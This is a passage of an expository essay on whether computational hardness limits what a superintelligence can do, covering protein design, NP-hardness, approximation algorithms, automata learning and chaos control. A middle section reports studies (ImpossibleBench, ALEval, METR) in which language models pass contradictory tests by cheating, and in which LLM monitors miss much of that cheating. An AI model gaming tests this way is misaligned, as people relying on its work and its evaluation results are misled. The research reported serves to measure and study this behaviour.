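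Researchers later used computers to choose the sequence. In *De Novo Protein Design*, Dahiyat and Mayo (1997) used a program to select an entirely new sequence for the backbone of a zinc finger, a natural protein fragment. The resulting sequence, FSD-1, had little resemblance to that of any known protein, and nuclear magnetic resonance showed that it folded into the intended shape.

Top7, which Brian Kuhlman and colleagues presented in 2003, went further because its overall fold had never been seen in nature. X-ray measurements showed a structure nearly identical to the computer model. The designers still had to run structure prediction calculations to check that no other shape had lower energy, but only for sequences they had chosen themselves. This is the restricted task Drexler had in mind.

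A later *Nature* review from David Baker's laboratory, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *From de novo protein design to molecular machine systems*, said that researchers could design a wide range of structures from scratch with atomic-level accuracy.

Useful functions were harder to achieve than stable shapes. As of 2012, according to Fleishman and Baker, newly designed enzymes sped up reactions far less than most natural enzymes. Rounds of random mutation and laboratory selection then improved the starting designs a hundredfold to a thousandfold. In another project, researchers designed two proteins to bind to each other and used selection to make them bind more than a hundred times as tightly. When they determined the structure of the improved pair, they found that one protein had turned 180 degrees from its planned position, but the two still bound tightly, which was the purpose of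 the design.

Natural proteins also tend to fold all at once, whereas Top7 passes through several stable, partly folded states. Fleishman and Baker suggest that natural selection favours folding all at once because partly folded proteins are more likely to clump together, which can harm the cell. The designers' goal was a stable protein of a given shape, and it did not include folding all at once.

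More recent design programs include generative models, which learn from existing examples and propose new sequences. *Tailored structured peptide design with a key-cutting machine approach* (2025) lists designed proteins that inhibit influenza, HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19, as well as enzymes for reactions that no known natural enzyme catalyzed. One generative model produced 34 peptides (short chains of amino acids) that worked against both of the main classes of bacteria. These successes show that designers can find a workable substitute, but not how many laboratory tests they need for each one that works, because the list leaves out the candidates that failed.

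### Design is hard too

A protein usually settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on both the forces within the molecule and the number of arrangements open to it. Predicting a structure means searching for that shape given a fixed sequence, while designing a protein means searching for a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. Fleishman and Baker explain that the designer is at a disadvantage here, which complicates Drexler's claim that design is easier.

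Suppose that N alternative shapes compete with the intended one, and that each has an energy higher by ΔE. The fraction of molecules in the intended shape is then

p = 1 / (1 + N·e^(−ΔE/kT)),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, N is 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. Keeping 99.9 percent of the molecules in the intended shape requires an energy gap of about 70 kilocalories per mole.

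Natural proteins already have such a gap, because natural selection has removed those without one. A prediction program can therefore make sizeable errors in its energy calculations and still identify the right shape. A new design may not have one, so a similar error may mean that the protein folds into a different shape.

This is consistent with Drexler's point that natural proteins are only barely stable, because a natural protein can have far lower energy than any single alternative and still be only slightly favoured over all of them together. At room temperature, about 65 of the 70 kilocalories are needed to offset the number of alternatives, which leaves a margin of about 4, at the bottom of the range that Drexler gave for natural proteins.

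Designers have several ways to create the gap. They can make the energy of the intended shape so low that no other shape is likely to match it. If they know the main competing shapes, they can also choose a sequence that makes those shapes unfavourable. When there are too many to list, they can use rules of thumb that prevent most bad outcomes at once. For example, designers avoid large hydrophobic patches on the surface because these tend to stick to other proteins.

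In the usual form of the first of these methods, the designer fixes the protein's backbone and gives each position a list of options, each consisting of an amino acid and an orientation for its side group. The total energy is the sum of a term for each chosen option and a term for each pair of chosen options. Pierce and Winfree (2002) proved in *Protein Design is NP-hard* that finding the combination with the lowest energy is NP-hard.

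The problem of colouring a graph with three colours, so that no two joined points match, can be rewritten as a protein design problem. Each point becomes a position in the protein, with three options that stand for the three colours. Each pair of joined points with the same colour adds one unit of energy, and all other energies are zero. The lowest possible energy is then zero exactly when three colours are enough. A fast general method for the design problem would therefore solve three-colouring, which is NP-complete. Real proteins can't have arbitrary energies, so the instances designers meet may be easier.

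Theorists had already proved a similar result for folding in 1998. They used a simplified model in which each amino acid is either hydrophobic or polar and the chain lies on a square or cubic grid. The best fold in this model is the one with the most contacts between hydrophobic amino acids that aren't neighbours on the chain, and finding it is NP-complete.

In these idealised forms, Drexler's proposal replaced one NP-hard problem with another. It could still work because designers don't need the sequence with the lowest possible energy. Exact methods have found the best sequence among as many as 10^234 combinations on a single processor core. On larger instances, a widely used random search method almost never found the best sequence. Yet designers had been producing working proteins with random search for years, which suggests that a protein can often work without the best sequence.

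Theorists changed the goal again to get an easier problem. *On the computational complexity of sequence design problems*, a 1996 report from Sandia National Laboratories, compared two methods that choose a sequence by minimising an energy. The "canonical" method fixes how many amino acids of each kind the sequence contains, and the report proved it intractable. The "grand canonical" method lets those numbers vary, and an efficient algorithm solves it exactly.

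In a simple version of the grand canonical method, the designer decides which positions should be hydrophobic. Contacts between hydrophobic positions lower the energy, and exposing one of them to water raises it. *A Combinatorial Toolbox for Protein Sequence Design and Landscape Analysis* explains that this problem can be treated as cutting a network in two so that the cut links have the smallest total weight, for which fast algorithms exist. If the designer also requires exactly k hydrophobic positions, the problem includes finding the k points with the most connections among themselves, which is NP-hard for networks in general.

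Solving the easier problem exactly does not guarantee a useful protein. The algorithm finds the sequence that best fits the intended shape according to the energy formula, but that sequence might fit another shape even better and fold into that instead. The Sandia report warned that sequence design problems can fail to make the original task easier. *Protein Sequence Optimization* (Torda, 2004) described strong theoretical reasons why this kind of design should fail, but also evidence that it had worked in practice. Researchers had to test designs such as FSD-1 and Top7 in the laboratory because calculations alone could not show whether the proteins would fold as intended.

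### AlphaFold and the problem that designers avoided

In 2012 Fleishman and Baker wrote that predicting a structure from the sequence alone was of little practical use for proteins longer than about 80 amino acids. Eight years later, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many natural proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching all possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. It learned from structures that experimenters had already determined, and it compares each new sequence with related ones from other organisms. These comparisons help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves.

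The NP-hardness proofs for the simplified folding problem cover arbitrary chains, so they never ruled out predicting the structures of natural proteins, which are a very unusual selection. A protein that took longer than the life of a cell to find its shape would be useless, so evolution has mostly left us with chains that fold quickly. AlphaFold succeeded on these chains without providing a fast method for every chain in the theorists' model.

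Protein design is weaker evidence for the reply than it first appears. Predicting the structures of natural proteins resisted a general solution for decades, but it was less intractable in practice than many people had supposed. The success of protein design therefore can't show that an agent could avoid a problem that really was intractable. It does show that changing the goal can bring results much sooner, since the designed protein alpha-4 preceded AlphaFold 2 by more than thirty years and Top7 preceded it by seventeen.

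The same history also counts against the objection. Protein folding was one of Ramez Naam's examples, but the worst-case hardness of the general problem did not reliably predict what a machine could do with natural proteins.

### When the new goal still serves the old one

Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on the goal. An engineer who needs a stable part for a molecular machine loses nothing by using a designed protein, but a biologist who wants to know the shape of a particular protein in a patient's cells can't use a designed one instead.

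A reasonable test is whether the person who set the goal would accept the result after learning how the agent got it. A delivery firm would probably accept parcel lockers if they cut costs and its customers didn't mind, but it would not accept an agent that marked every parcel as delivered without delivering any.

AI systems already make substitutions that fail this criterion. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models exploit a programming task's tests when they can't complete the task as specified. The researchers took tasks from two existing collections and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. No correct program could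 pass, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time on 349 tasks from real software projects when one test expected the wrong result, and 54 percent of the time when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated only 2.9 percent of the time on 103 shorter programming problems with one wrong test. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models were more likely to cheat on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so difficulty does not seem to have been the main cause.

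The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strictest instructions. Some of the loose instructions made the impossible request that the models both follow the specification and pass all the tests, so a model might have taken passing the tests to be the real goal.

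Newer models still varied widely. *ALEval*, a 2026 forum post, reused the 103 shorter problems and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the impossible tests 92.2 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 80.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 3.9 percent. When asked afterwards whether they had "reward hacked", or exploited the scoring, Gemini and GPT-5.4 admitted it every time. The author took this as a sign that the models were confused about the task rather than trying to deceive. That is plausible, but a model that knowingly broke the rules could also have admitted it when asked. The author also suspected that repeated error messages had led some models to cheat.

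Models often cheated less when they could hand a faulty task back to a person. When Zhong and colleagues gave them this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Reporting that a task is impossible also changes the goal, and the person who set the task can accept or reject that change.

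The test is harder to apply when people can't tell what an agent did. Zhong and colleagues had other language models check the records of each attempt for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the shorter problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the software tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted an agent's claim that a change kept the program compatible with older versions, although the change contradicted the task.

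It is safer to check the result in a way the agent can't influence. X-ray measurements did this for Top7, since the protein's actual shape didn't depend on the designers' energy formula. In the programming experiments, hiding the tests from the models cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks.

None of this supports the claim that computational hardness would keep a superintelligence weak. An agent pursuing its own goals has good reason to reject substitutes that don't serve them. Cheating matters when people rely on an AI to pursue their goals, or when they use its test results to judge what it can do.

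The second problem arose in June 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its usual testing set-up, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

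| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly ahead of other leading systems. The highest estimate counts as successes tasks that the model did not carry out as required, so it can't show that the model could do work that takes a skilled programmer 270 hours.

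## Accepting answers that are good enough

An agent can also keep the same problem and goal but accept an answer that is worse than the best one. This often takes much less computation, because a large part of the work on an NP-hard problem goes into finding the last small improvement and proving that nothing better exists. A delivery firm loses little if its van drives one percent further than necessary. For some problems, though, even a rough answer is as hard to find as the exact one.

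### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon described the strategy in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He thought people lacked the knowledge and powers of calculation to compare all their options and choose the best, as economists usually assumed they did. In his model, a person sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come.

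Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he asked how little a simple organism needs to work out to survive. The organism wanders over a network of paths with food at a few random points, and it can see only a few moves ahead. Suppose each move brings 1,000 new points into view and one point in 10,000 has food. The organism has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no food on any one move, but only about one chance in 22,000 of seeing none in a hundred moves. It can survive without planning a best route, as long as food is common enough for the distance it can see.

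The same arithmetic applies to any search in which an agent can draw options at random and check them. If one option in 1,000 is acceptable, the chance that n draws all fail is 0.999^n. That chance falls to one percent when n is ln(0.01)/ln(0.999), or about 4,600. The total number of options doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,600 draws give a 99 percent chance of success whether there are a million options or 10^1000.

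The number of samples an agent needs depends heavily on the fraction of options that are acceptable. If only one in 10^30 is acceptable, the agent needs about 4.6 × 10^30 samples, which would take roughly 146,000 years at a billion billion checks a second. In many hard problems, this fraction shrinks exponentially as the instance grows. Drexler's proteins were an extreme case, which is why his engineers needed design rules. Options also have to be easy to check. A drug company can't put 4,600 compounds through clinical trials to find one that works.

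An answer can rank above almost all the other options and still be poor. If an agent draws 4,600 random tours of a thousand cities scattered at random over a square and keeps the shortest, that tour almost certainly ranks in the best 0.1 percent of all tours. Yet it is more than twenty times as long as the shortest possible tour, because nearly all tours zigzag across the square. To find a good tour, the agent has to use the fact that good tours mostly link cities that are close together.

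### Heuristics and guarantees

The simplest heuristic of this kind always goes to the nearest unvisited city. David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested such methods on randomly scattered cities in the 1990s. Nearest-neighbour tours were about 25 percent longer than a calculated lower bound on the shortest tour. The Lin–Kernighan method, which repeatedly exchanges a few legs of the tour for shorter ones, came within about 2 percent of that bound. These figures are averages, and the nearest-neighbour rule can do far worse on awkward arrangements of cities.

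An approximation guarantee is a proved bound that covers every instance. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found a fast method that never returns a tour more than 3/2 times as long as the shortest. It requires distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct trip is never longer than a detour through a third city. It works as follows:

1. Connect all the cities with the shortest possible network of roads. Removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a network that connects every city, so the new network is no longer than that tour.
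2. Find the cities where an odd number of roads meet, and add the shortest set of extra roads that pairs them up. The shortest tour passes through these cities in some order. Pairing each with the next, starting from either the first or the second, gives two possible pairings whose combined length is at most that of the tour. The shorter pairing is therefore at most half as long as the tour.
3. Every city now has an even number of roads, so a round trip can use each road exactly once. Follow it, but skip any city already visited. By the triangle inequality, skipping never adds distance.

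The total is at most 3/2 times the length of the shortest tour. Nobody improved on this ratio for general distances of this kind until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved a ratio about 10^−36 lower for a randomised method. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (2026) mentions further improvements since.

Special structure allows better guarantees. In the graphic version of the problem, the distance between two places is the number of links on the shortest path between them in a network. In *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026) lowered the guaranteed ratio for this version from 7/5 to 89/64, or about 1.39, the first improvement in 14 years. They also proved a ratio of 1.3 for networks where every place has exactly four links and removing any three places leaves the rest connected.

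A method can do far better on a particular instance than its general guarantee requires. Gupta and colleagues measure their tours against a lower bound, which they obtain by letting a tour use fractions of links. In one of their example networks, the lower bound is 26 and their method finds a tour of at most 27. The general guarantee alone would allow a tour of 36.

Without the triangle inequality, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. Deciding whether a round trip can visit each of n towns exactly once using only existing roads is NP-complete. Setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 1,000n if none does turns this into a shortest-tour problem. If such a round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, and otherwise it is longer than 1,000n. A fast method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest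 tour would therefore answer the NP-complete question quickly.

Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in 1996 that when cities lie in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines, a fast method can get as close to the optimum as anyone likes. But the number of steps rises steeply as the permitted margin ε shrinks. An improved version of Arora's method takes about n · (log n)^(c/ε) steps for n cities, where c is a constant. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, a thousand cities would need about 10^13 steps for a margin of 10 percent and 10^103 for 1 percent. Later methods are much faster, but their running time still grows exponentially with 1/ε.

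This supports the warning in the forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* that the work can grow exponentially as the bar for "good enough" rises. One of the post's examples, choosing what to pack under an airline's weight limit, fits less well. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a known method can get within a fraction ε of the best possible value for n items in about n³/ε steps. Tightening the margin from 10 percent to 1 percent therefore only multiplies the work by ten. For a hundred items, the 1 percent margin takes about a hundred million steps, which a laptop can finish in about a second. If the suitcase also has a volume limit, no method with such modest growth exists unless P = NP.

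A commenter on the post made the simpler objection that a language model can pass the packing problem to a specialised solver, and that nobody minds if the result is slightly worse than the best. The post's author replied that such problems also involve subjective judgements, which can be hard to specify fully for a solver. Replying to another comment, the author mostly agreed with Gwern's counter-arguments and described complexity as a soft limit that applies in some circumstances.

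### Travelling salesman records

Exact solutions are possible for surprisingly large instances. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The work took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and colleagues announced the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

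Researchers can handle much larger instances if they accept a tour within a small margin of the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest. Researchers can establish such a margin without knowing the shortest tour. They use a heuristic to find a good tour, and a separate calculation to find a lower bound on the length of the shortest one. That calculation uses the same idea of fractional links, with many extra conditions. The margin is the gap between the good tour's length and the lower bound. It applies only to this set of places, but that is enough for an agent that wants to visit them.

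Gwern points out that removing the last fraction of a percent of error can take an enormous amount of computation. A superintelligence that insisted on finding the shortest possible world tour might use far more resources finding it than the shorter tour could save.

### Problems that lack good approximations

MAX-3SAT is harder to approximate well than the travelling salesman problem in a plane. It uses the same kind of conditions as 3-SAT, each on three different switches, but the goal is to satisfy as many of them as possible. A random setting gets all three switches in a condition wrong with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average. A simple refinement guarantees at least 7/8 by setting the switches one at a time, each so that the expected number of satisfied conditions doesn't fall.

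Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the conditions above 7/8, even in formulas where some setting satisfies all of them. A fast method that always satisfied 88 percent of the conditions in such formulas would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) explains that results of this kind usually start from the PCP theorem. The theorem shows that one can rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads only a few random symbols has a good chance of catching any error. Håstad used a version in which the checker reads three symbols, and turned each possible check into conditions on switches. Some setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions if the original statement is true, but no setting satisfies much more than 7/8 of them if it is false. Any method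 that reliably satisfied more than 7/8 of the conditions in satisfiable formulas could therefore distinguish the two cases.

Many problems still have a gap between the best guarantee and the strongest proof of hardness. The table below includes three of them: the travelling salesman problem with the triangle inequality, maximum cut and smallest vertex cover. Maximum cut is the task of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Smallest vertex cover is the task of finding the smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every link. If OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, the guarantees for maximum cut and vertex cover are already the best possible unless P = NP.

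| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What no fast method can guarantee unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, cities in a plane | Any margin above the shortest tour | The exact shortest tour |
| Travelling salesman, triangle inequality | Slightly under 3/2 times the shortest | Less than 123/122 times the shortest |
| Maximum cut | About 87.8 percent of the largest cut | More than 16/17, or about 94.1 percent |
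| Smallest vertex cover | Twice the smallest | Less than √2, or about 1.41, times the smallest |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the conditions | More than 7/8 by any fixed margin |
| Largest clique | Almost nothing | A factor of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero |

The largest clique in a social network is the largest group of people who all know one another. Naming a single person gives a clique within a factor of n of the largest, where n is the number of people. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that no fast method can guarantee a much better factor, meaning n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP. The theorem concerns very large networks, but we can illustrate its strength with a network of a million people. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 250,000, so a method could meet even the ruled-out guarantee by finding a group of three when the largest clique has 750,000 people.

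OpenAI has claimed a further example involving the closest vector problem, according to the company's list of results quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The task is to find the point of a regular grid, usually in hundreds of dimensions, that lies nearest to a given location. According to the list, it is hard to find even a point whose distance exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size. The company also published a Lean proof of each result, which is strong but not conclusive evidence.

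Restating a problem can also make an approximation guarantee worthless, even when an exact solution to one form gives an exact solution to the other. The points outside a vertex cover have no links between them, so finding the smallest cover also finds the largest set of points with no links between them. Suppose a network of 1,000 points has a smallest cover of 500. A method that guarantees a cover at most twice the smallest size may return all 1,000 points, which leaves no points for the unlinked set, when the largest such set has 500.

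*Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* gives a similar warning about planning a route that must include certain streets. Exact translations connect this problem with the travelling salesman problem, but an approximation guarantee for one does not automatically hold for the other.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not affect the theorems in the table's right-hand column, which need only P ≠ NP. But those theorems exclude only polynomial-time methods, and researchers had relied on the hypothesis to exclude many slower ones. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It holds that no algorithm solves general satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Under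 this assumption, distinguishing formulas that can be fully satisfied from those in which a certain fixed fraction of conditions must fail still takes nearly exponential time, though the argument does not recover the 7/8 figure.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that the new algorithms solve MAX-3SAT exactly in slightly less than exponential time. Its calculations also show that one family of these algorithms gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. That number has more than 1,800 digits, so no agent will ever write down an instance large enough for them to help.

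### Whether approximation cures intractability

Cognitive scientists have had a similar dispute. In many models of the mind, people reason by Bayesian inference, which means they update the probabilities of possible explanations as evidence arrives. Calculating those probabilities exactly is NP-hard when there are many interrelated facts. Defenders of the models replied that the brain only approximates the probabilities.

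In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij pointed to proofs that approximate inference is intractable too. Someone who answers "one half" to every question about a probability is never wrong by more than 0.5, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard.

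Kwisthout and colleagues argued that saying brains approximate explains nothing by itself, though they did not rule out that brains do. If people find some inferences easy, those inferences must have some property that makes them easy, and a theory of the mind has to identify it. Likewise, someone who answers the complexity objection by saying that a superintelligence will approximate still has to show that a tractable version of its problem exists.

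These are worst-case results too, and everyday instances may be much easier. Planning software already solves satisfiability problems with millions of conditions, often satisfying all of them rather than just 7/8. But appealing to the worst case explains no more than appealing to approximation does, unless someone can say how everyday instances differ.

In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised method for approximate Bayesian inference that works when there are few observations and none of the probabilities in the model is too close to zero. This is the kind of answer Kwisthout and colleagues asked for, since a modeller can check whether a particular task meets these conditions.

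Typical instances are not always easy, either. Consider a large network in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other. A simple way to build a clique, a group whose members all know each other, is to repeatedly add anyone who knows everyone chosen so far. This gives a clique about half the size of the largest. Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether a fast method could do better by any fixed percentage, and for decades nobody found one. Walsh's remark that heuristics have limits too seems right for problems like this one.

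### What would count as a practical limit

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider whether complexity theory can predict what a superintelligence will be unable to do. They accept that complexity limits will apply to any such system, but think these limits often matter little in practice, because heuristics can do very well with far less computation, as in chess.

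According to Genewein and colleagues, a practically relevant negative result would have to identify problems that are computationally hard and lack good approximate solutions. They write that current theoretical understanding of this area is much more limited. The theorems on MAX-3SAT and cliques do not establish a practical limit, because they show only that no fast method succeeds on every instance. A practical limit would have to cover the instances that arise in curing a disease or designing a reactor, and nobody has shown that such work requires finding large cliques in arbitrary networks.

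The absence of such a theorem is only weak evidence that good approximations exist. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems of interest, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be, or how much computation it takes, may be to find approximations and run them. They compare this with data compression. Every string of data has a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and any shorter program introduces errors. The smallest possible error at each program length varies from string to string, and no general procedure can calculate it in advance.

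They therefore recommend forecasting mainly from measurements, with theory in support. One method is to fit curves that relate an AI system's test performance to the computing power used to train it, then extend them to larger systems. Such curves have often predicted performance well within a single family of models but have failed in other settings.

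## Observing and correcting instead of predicting

An agent that restates a problem, changes the goal or accepts a rougher answer still has a problem to solve by computation. It may need much less computation if it can gather information along the way. It can ask well-chosen questions, or watch a system and correct it without predicting where the system will go.

### Learning a machine by pressing its buttons

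Imagine a sealed box with a lamp and two buttons, A and B. Inside is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state according to the button pressed. The state determines whether the lamp is on. A learner has to find rules that predict whether the lamp will be on after any sequence of presses.

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that learning an automaton from only random sequences and their results is as hard as breaking standard cryptography, such as the RSA system. Even predicting the results slightly better than a coin toss is that hard. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt their own messages, and so produce as many examples as they like of encrypted messages paired with the originals. Kearns and Valiant showed that an automaton of manageable size can decrypt these messages if it reads them in a suitable form. A program that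 could learn every automaton from examples could therefore learn to decrypt.

Two years earlier, Dana Angluin had published a fast method called L* for a learner that can choose the sequences. This learner can reset the box, press any buttons and look at the lamp. It can also propose a full set of rules to a teacher, who either confirms them or gives a sequence where they fail.

Suppose the lamp starts on, button A switches it on or off, and button B does nothing. L* makes five tests:

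| Buttons pressed after a reset | Lamp |
|---|---|
| None | On |
| B | On |
| A | Off |
| A, then B | Off |
| A, then A | On |

L* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until a test distinguishes them. Pressing B gives the same result as pressing nothing, so L* treats both as the starting state. Pressing A turns the lamp off, so there must be another state, and L* tries each button from there. Each result matches a state it already has. It therefore proposes a two-state machine in which A switches between the states and B changes nothing, and the teacher confirms it.

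A machine with three states shows what happens when the first proposal is wrong. Suppose the lamp is on only when the number of A presses is a multiple of three. It is off after one press and after two, so L* treats these as the same state and proposes that the lamp never comes back on. The teacher replies with a counterexample of three presses, which turn the lamp back on. Another press turns the lamp on after two presses but not after one, so L* separates the two states and includes another press of A in its later tests.

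Every such correction reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most n − 1 corrections to learn a machine with n states. For 100 states and two buttons, L* needs at most about three million tests if the teacher's examples are never longer than 100 presses. A learner without a teacher can check its proposed rules on random sequences instead. Rules that fail on one percent of sequences have about a one percent chance of passing 460 checks.

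L* doesn't break any codes, because it needs to run the machine that contains the secret on any input it chooses and see the result. A codebreaker has only encrypted messages and a public key. The difficulty that Kearns and Valiant identified is in reconstructing the machine from examples the learner didn't choose.

In 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved that, under similar cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can learn general logical formulas, even if the learner can test any input. The same holds for nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once and accept an input if any path does. Their proof uses encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can have other messages decrypted, so testing more inputs doesn't help the learner. Choosing which inputs to test does help with ordinary automata, because a few short tests are enough to tell their states apart.

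### Holding a chaotic system steady

Measurement can also make a long forecast unnecessary. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number in that range. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. Each step is easy to calculate, but the system is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially, doubling at each step on average. After 33 steps, an error of 10^−10 in the starting value grows to about 0.9, which is nearly the whole range, so the forecast is worthless.

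A general formula appears in Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*. If ε is the starting error, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow, a prediction lasts for about

T = (1/λ) · ln(δ/(Cε))

steps, where C is a constant. Here λ is ln 2, and setting C and δ to 1 gives 33 steps. Since ε is inside the logarithm, measuring the starting value a million times more accurately adds only about 20 steps.

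But suppose the goal is to keep x near 3/4. Although the rule maps 3/4 to itself, small deviations grow, because a deviation of d becomes −2d − 4d² at the next step. A controller can measure d at each step and add 2d to the result, which leaves a deviation of only −4d². If x starts at 0.76, the correction shrinks the deviation from 0.01 to 0.0004 in one step and to less than a millionth in the next, whereas without it the deviation would roughly double in the first step.

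The controller never predicts more than one step ahead, and its measurements can be crude. If each is wrong by up to 0.001, the deviation settles at no more than about 0.002 and stays there as long as the controller keeps measuring. The forecaster started with a measurement ten million times as accurate and still lost track after 33 steps.

Delay makes control harder. If a measurement arrives k steps late, the controller has to calculate where the system has gone in the meantime, and the measurement error doubles about k times. In this example, a delay of three steps leaves a deviation of up to about 0.016. A delay of ten steps makes control impossible, because the error is then as large as the whole range. The controller therefore still has to predict, but only over the time it takes to react.

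Physicists have controlled real chaotic systems in much the same way. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) reports that small adjustments to one parameter of a chaotic system can turn its motion into any one of many regular, repeating motions. In the map, the number 4 could serve as the parameter. When x is 0.76, raising the 4 to 4.11 for one step brings the next value back to about 0.75. Other corrections would instead hold the map to its cycle between about 0.345 and 0.905. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because the controller can work out what it needs from past measurements.

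Small adjustments work only when the system is already close to the desired motion, so the controller may have to wait. Ott and colleagues list the length of this wait and the effect of noise as important issues. The map comes within 0.01 of 3/4 about once every 68 steps on average. A controller that waits for one of these visits never has to move x by more than about 0.02.

Exploiting the chaos can shorten the wait. A push of one millionth doubles about twenty times before it becomes as large as the whole range, so a well-chosen push that small can send the map almost anywhere in about twenty steps. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) described a simple procedure for steering certain chaotic systems this way and showed that it works even with some noise. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported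 the first experiment to confirm that such steering works in a physical system.

### Catching a ball

Fielders in baseball and cricket also replace a hard prediction with repeated observation. Predicting where a high ball will land means accounting for its speed, direction and spin, as well as air resistance and wind. A fielder can ignore all of these by waiting until the ball is high, then watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays the same.

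If the ball is h metres above eye level and the angle of gaze is θ, the fielder is h/tan θ metres from the point directly below the ball. If the fielder keeps θ constant, this distance shrinks in proportion to the height and reaches zero when the ball comes down to eye level. At an angle of 45 degrees, the fielder is 20 metres away when the ball is 20 metres up, and 2 metres away when it is 2 metres up. If a gust of wind changes the angle, the fielder speeds up or slows down to restore it.

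Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders in the 1990s and found that they followed a slightly different rule, which also works while the ball is rising. They ran so that tan θ increased at a steady rate. This brings the fielder to the ball for the same reason. As the ball's height falls to zero, the angle can stay above zero only if the distance falls to zero too.

Fielders can't use either rule to work out where the ball will land or whether they can get there in time. Someone who only wants to catch the ball has no use for that information, but a spectator choosing a seat in the hope of catching one needs to predict where balls will land.

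### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

Gwern's maxim about predicting stable processes and controlling unstable ones comes from Freeman Dyson's account of a lecture on weather control that John von Neumann gave in about 1950. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that von Neumann may not have used those words. In Dyson's account, von Neumann planned to use computers to identify the unstable regions of the atmosphere, and aircraft carrying smoke generators to warm or cool the air there and so steer the weather. Von Neumann expected weather control to be routine by the 1960s.

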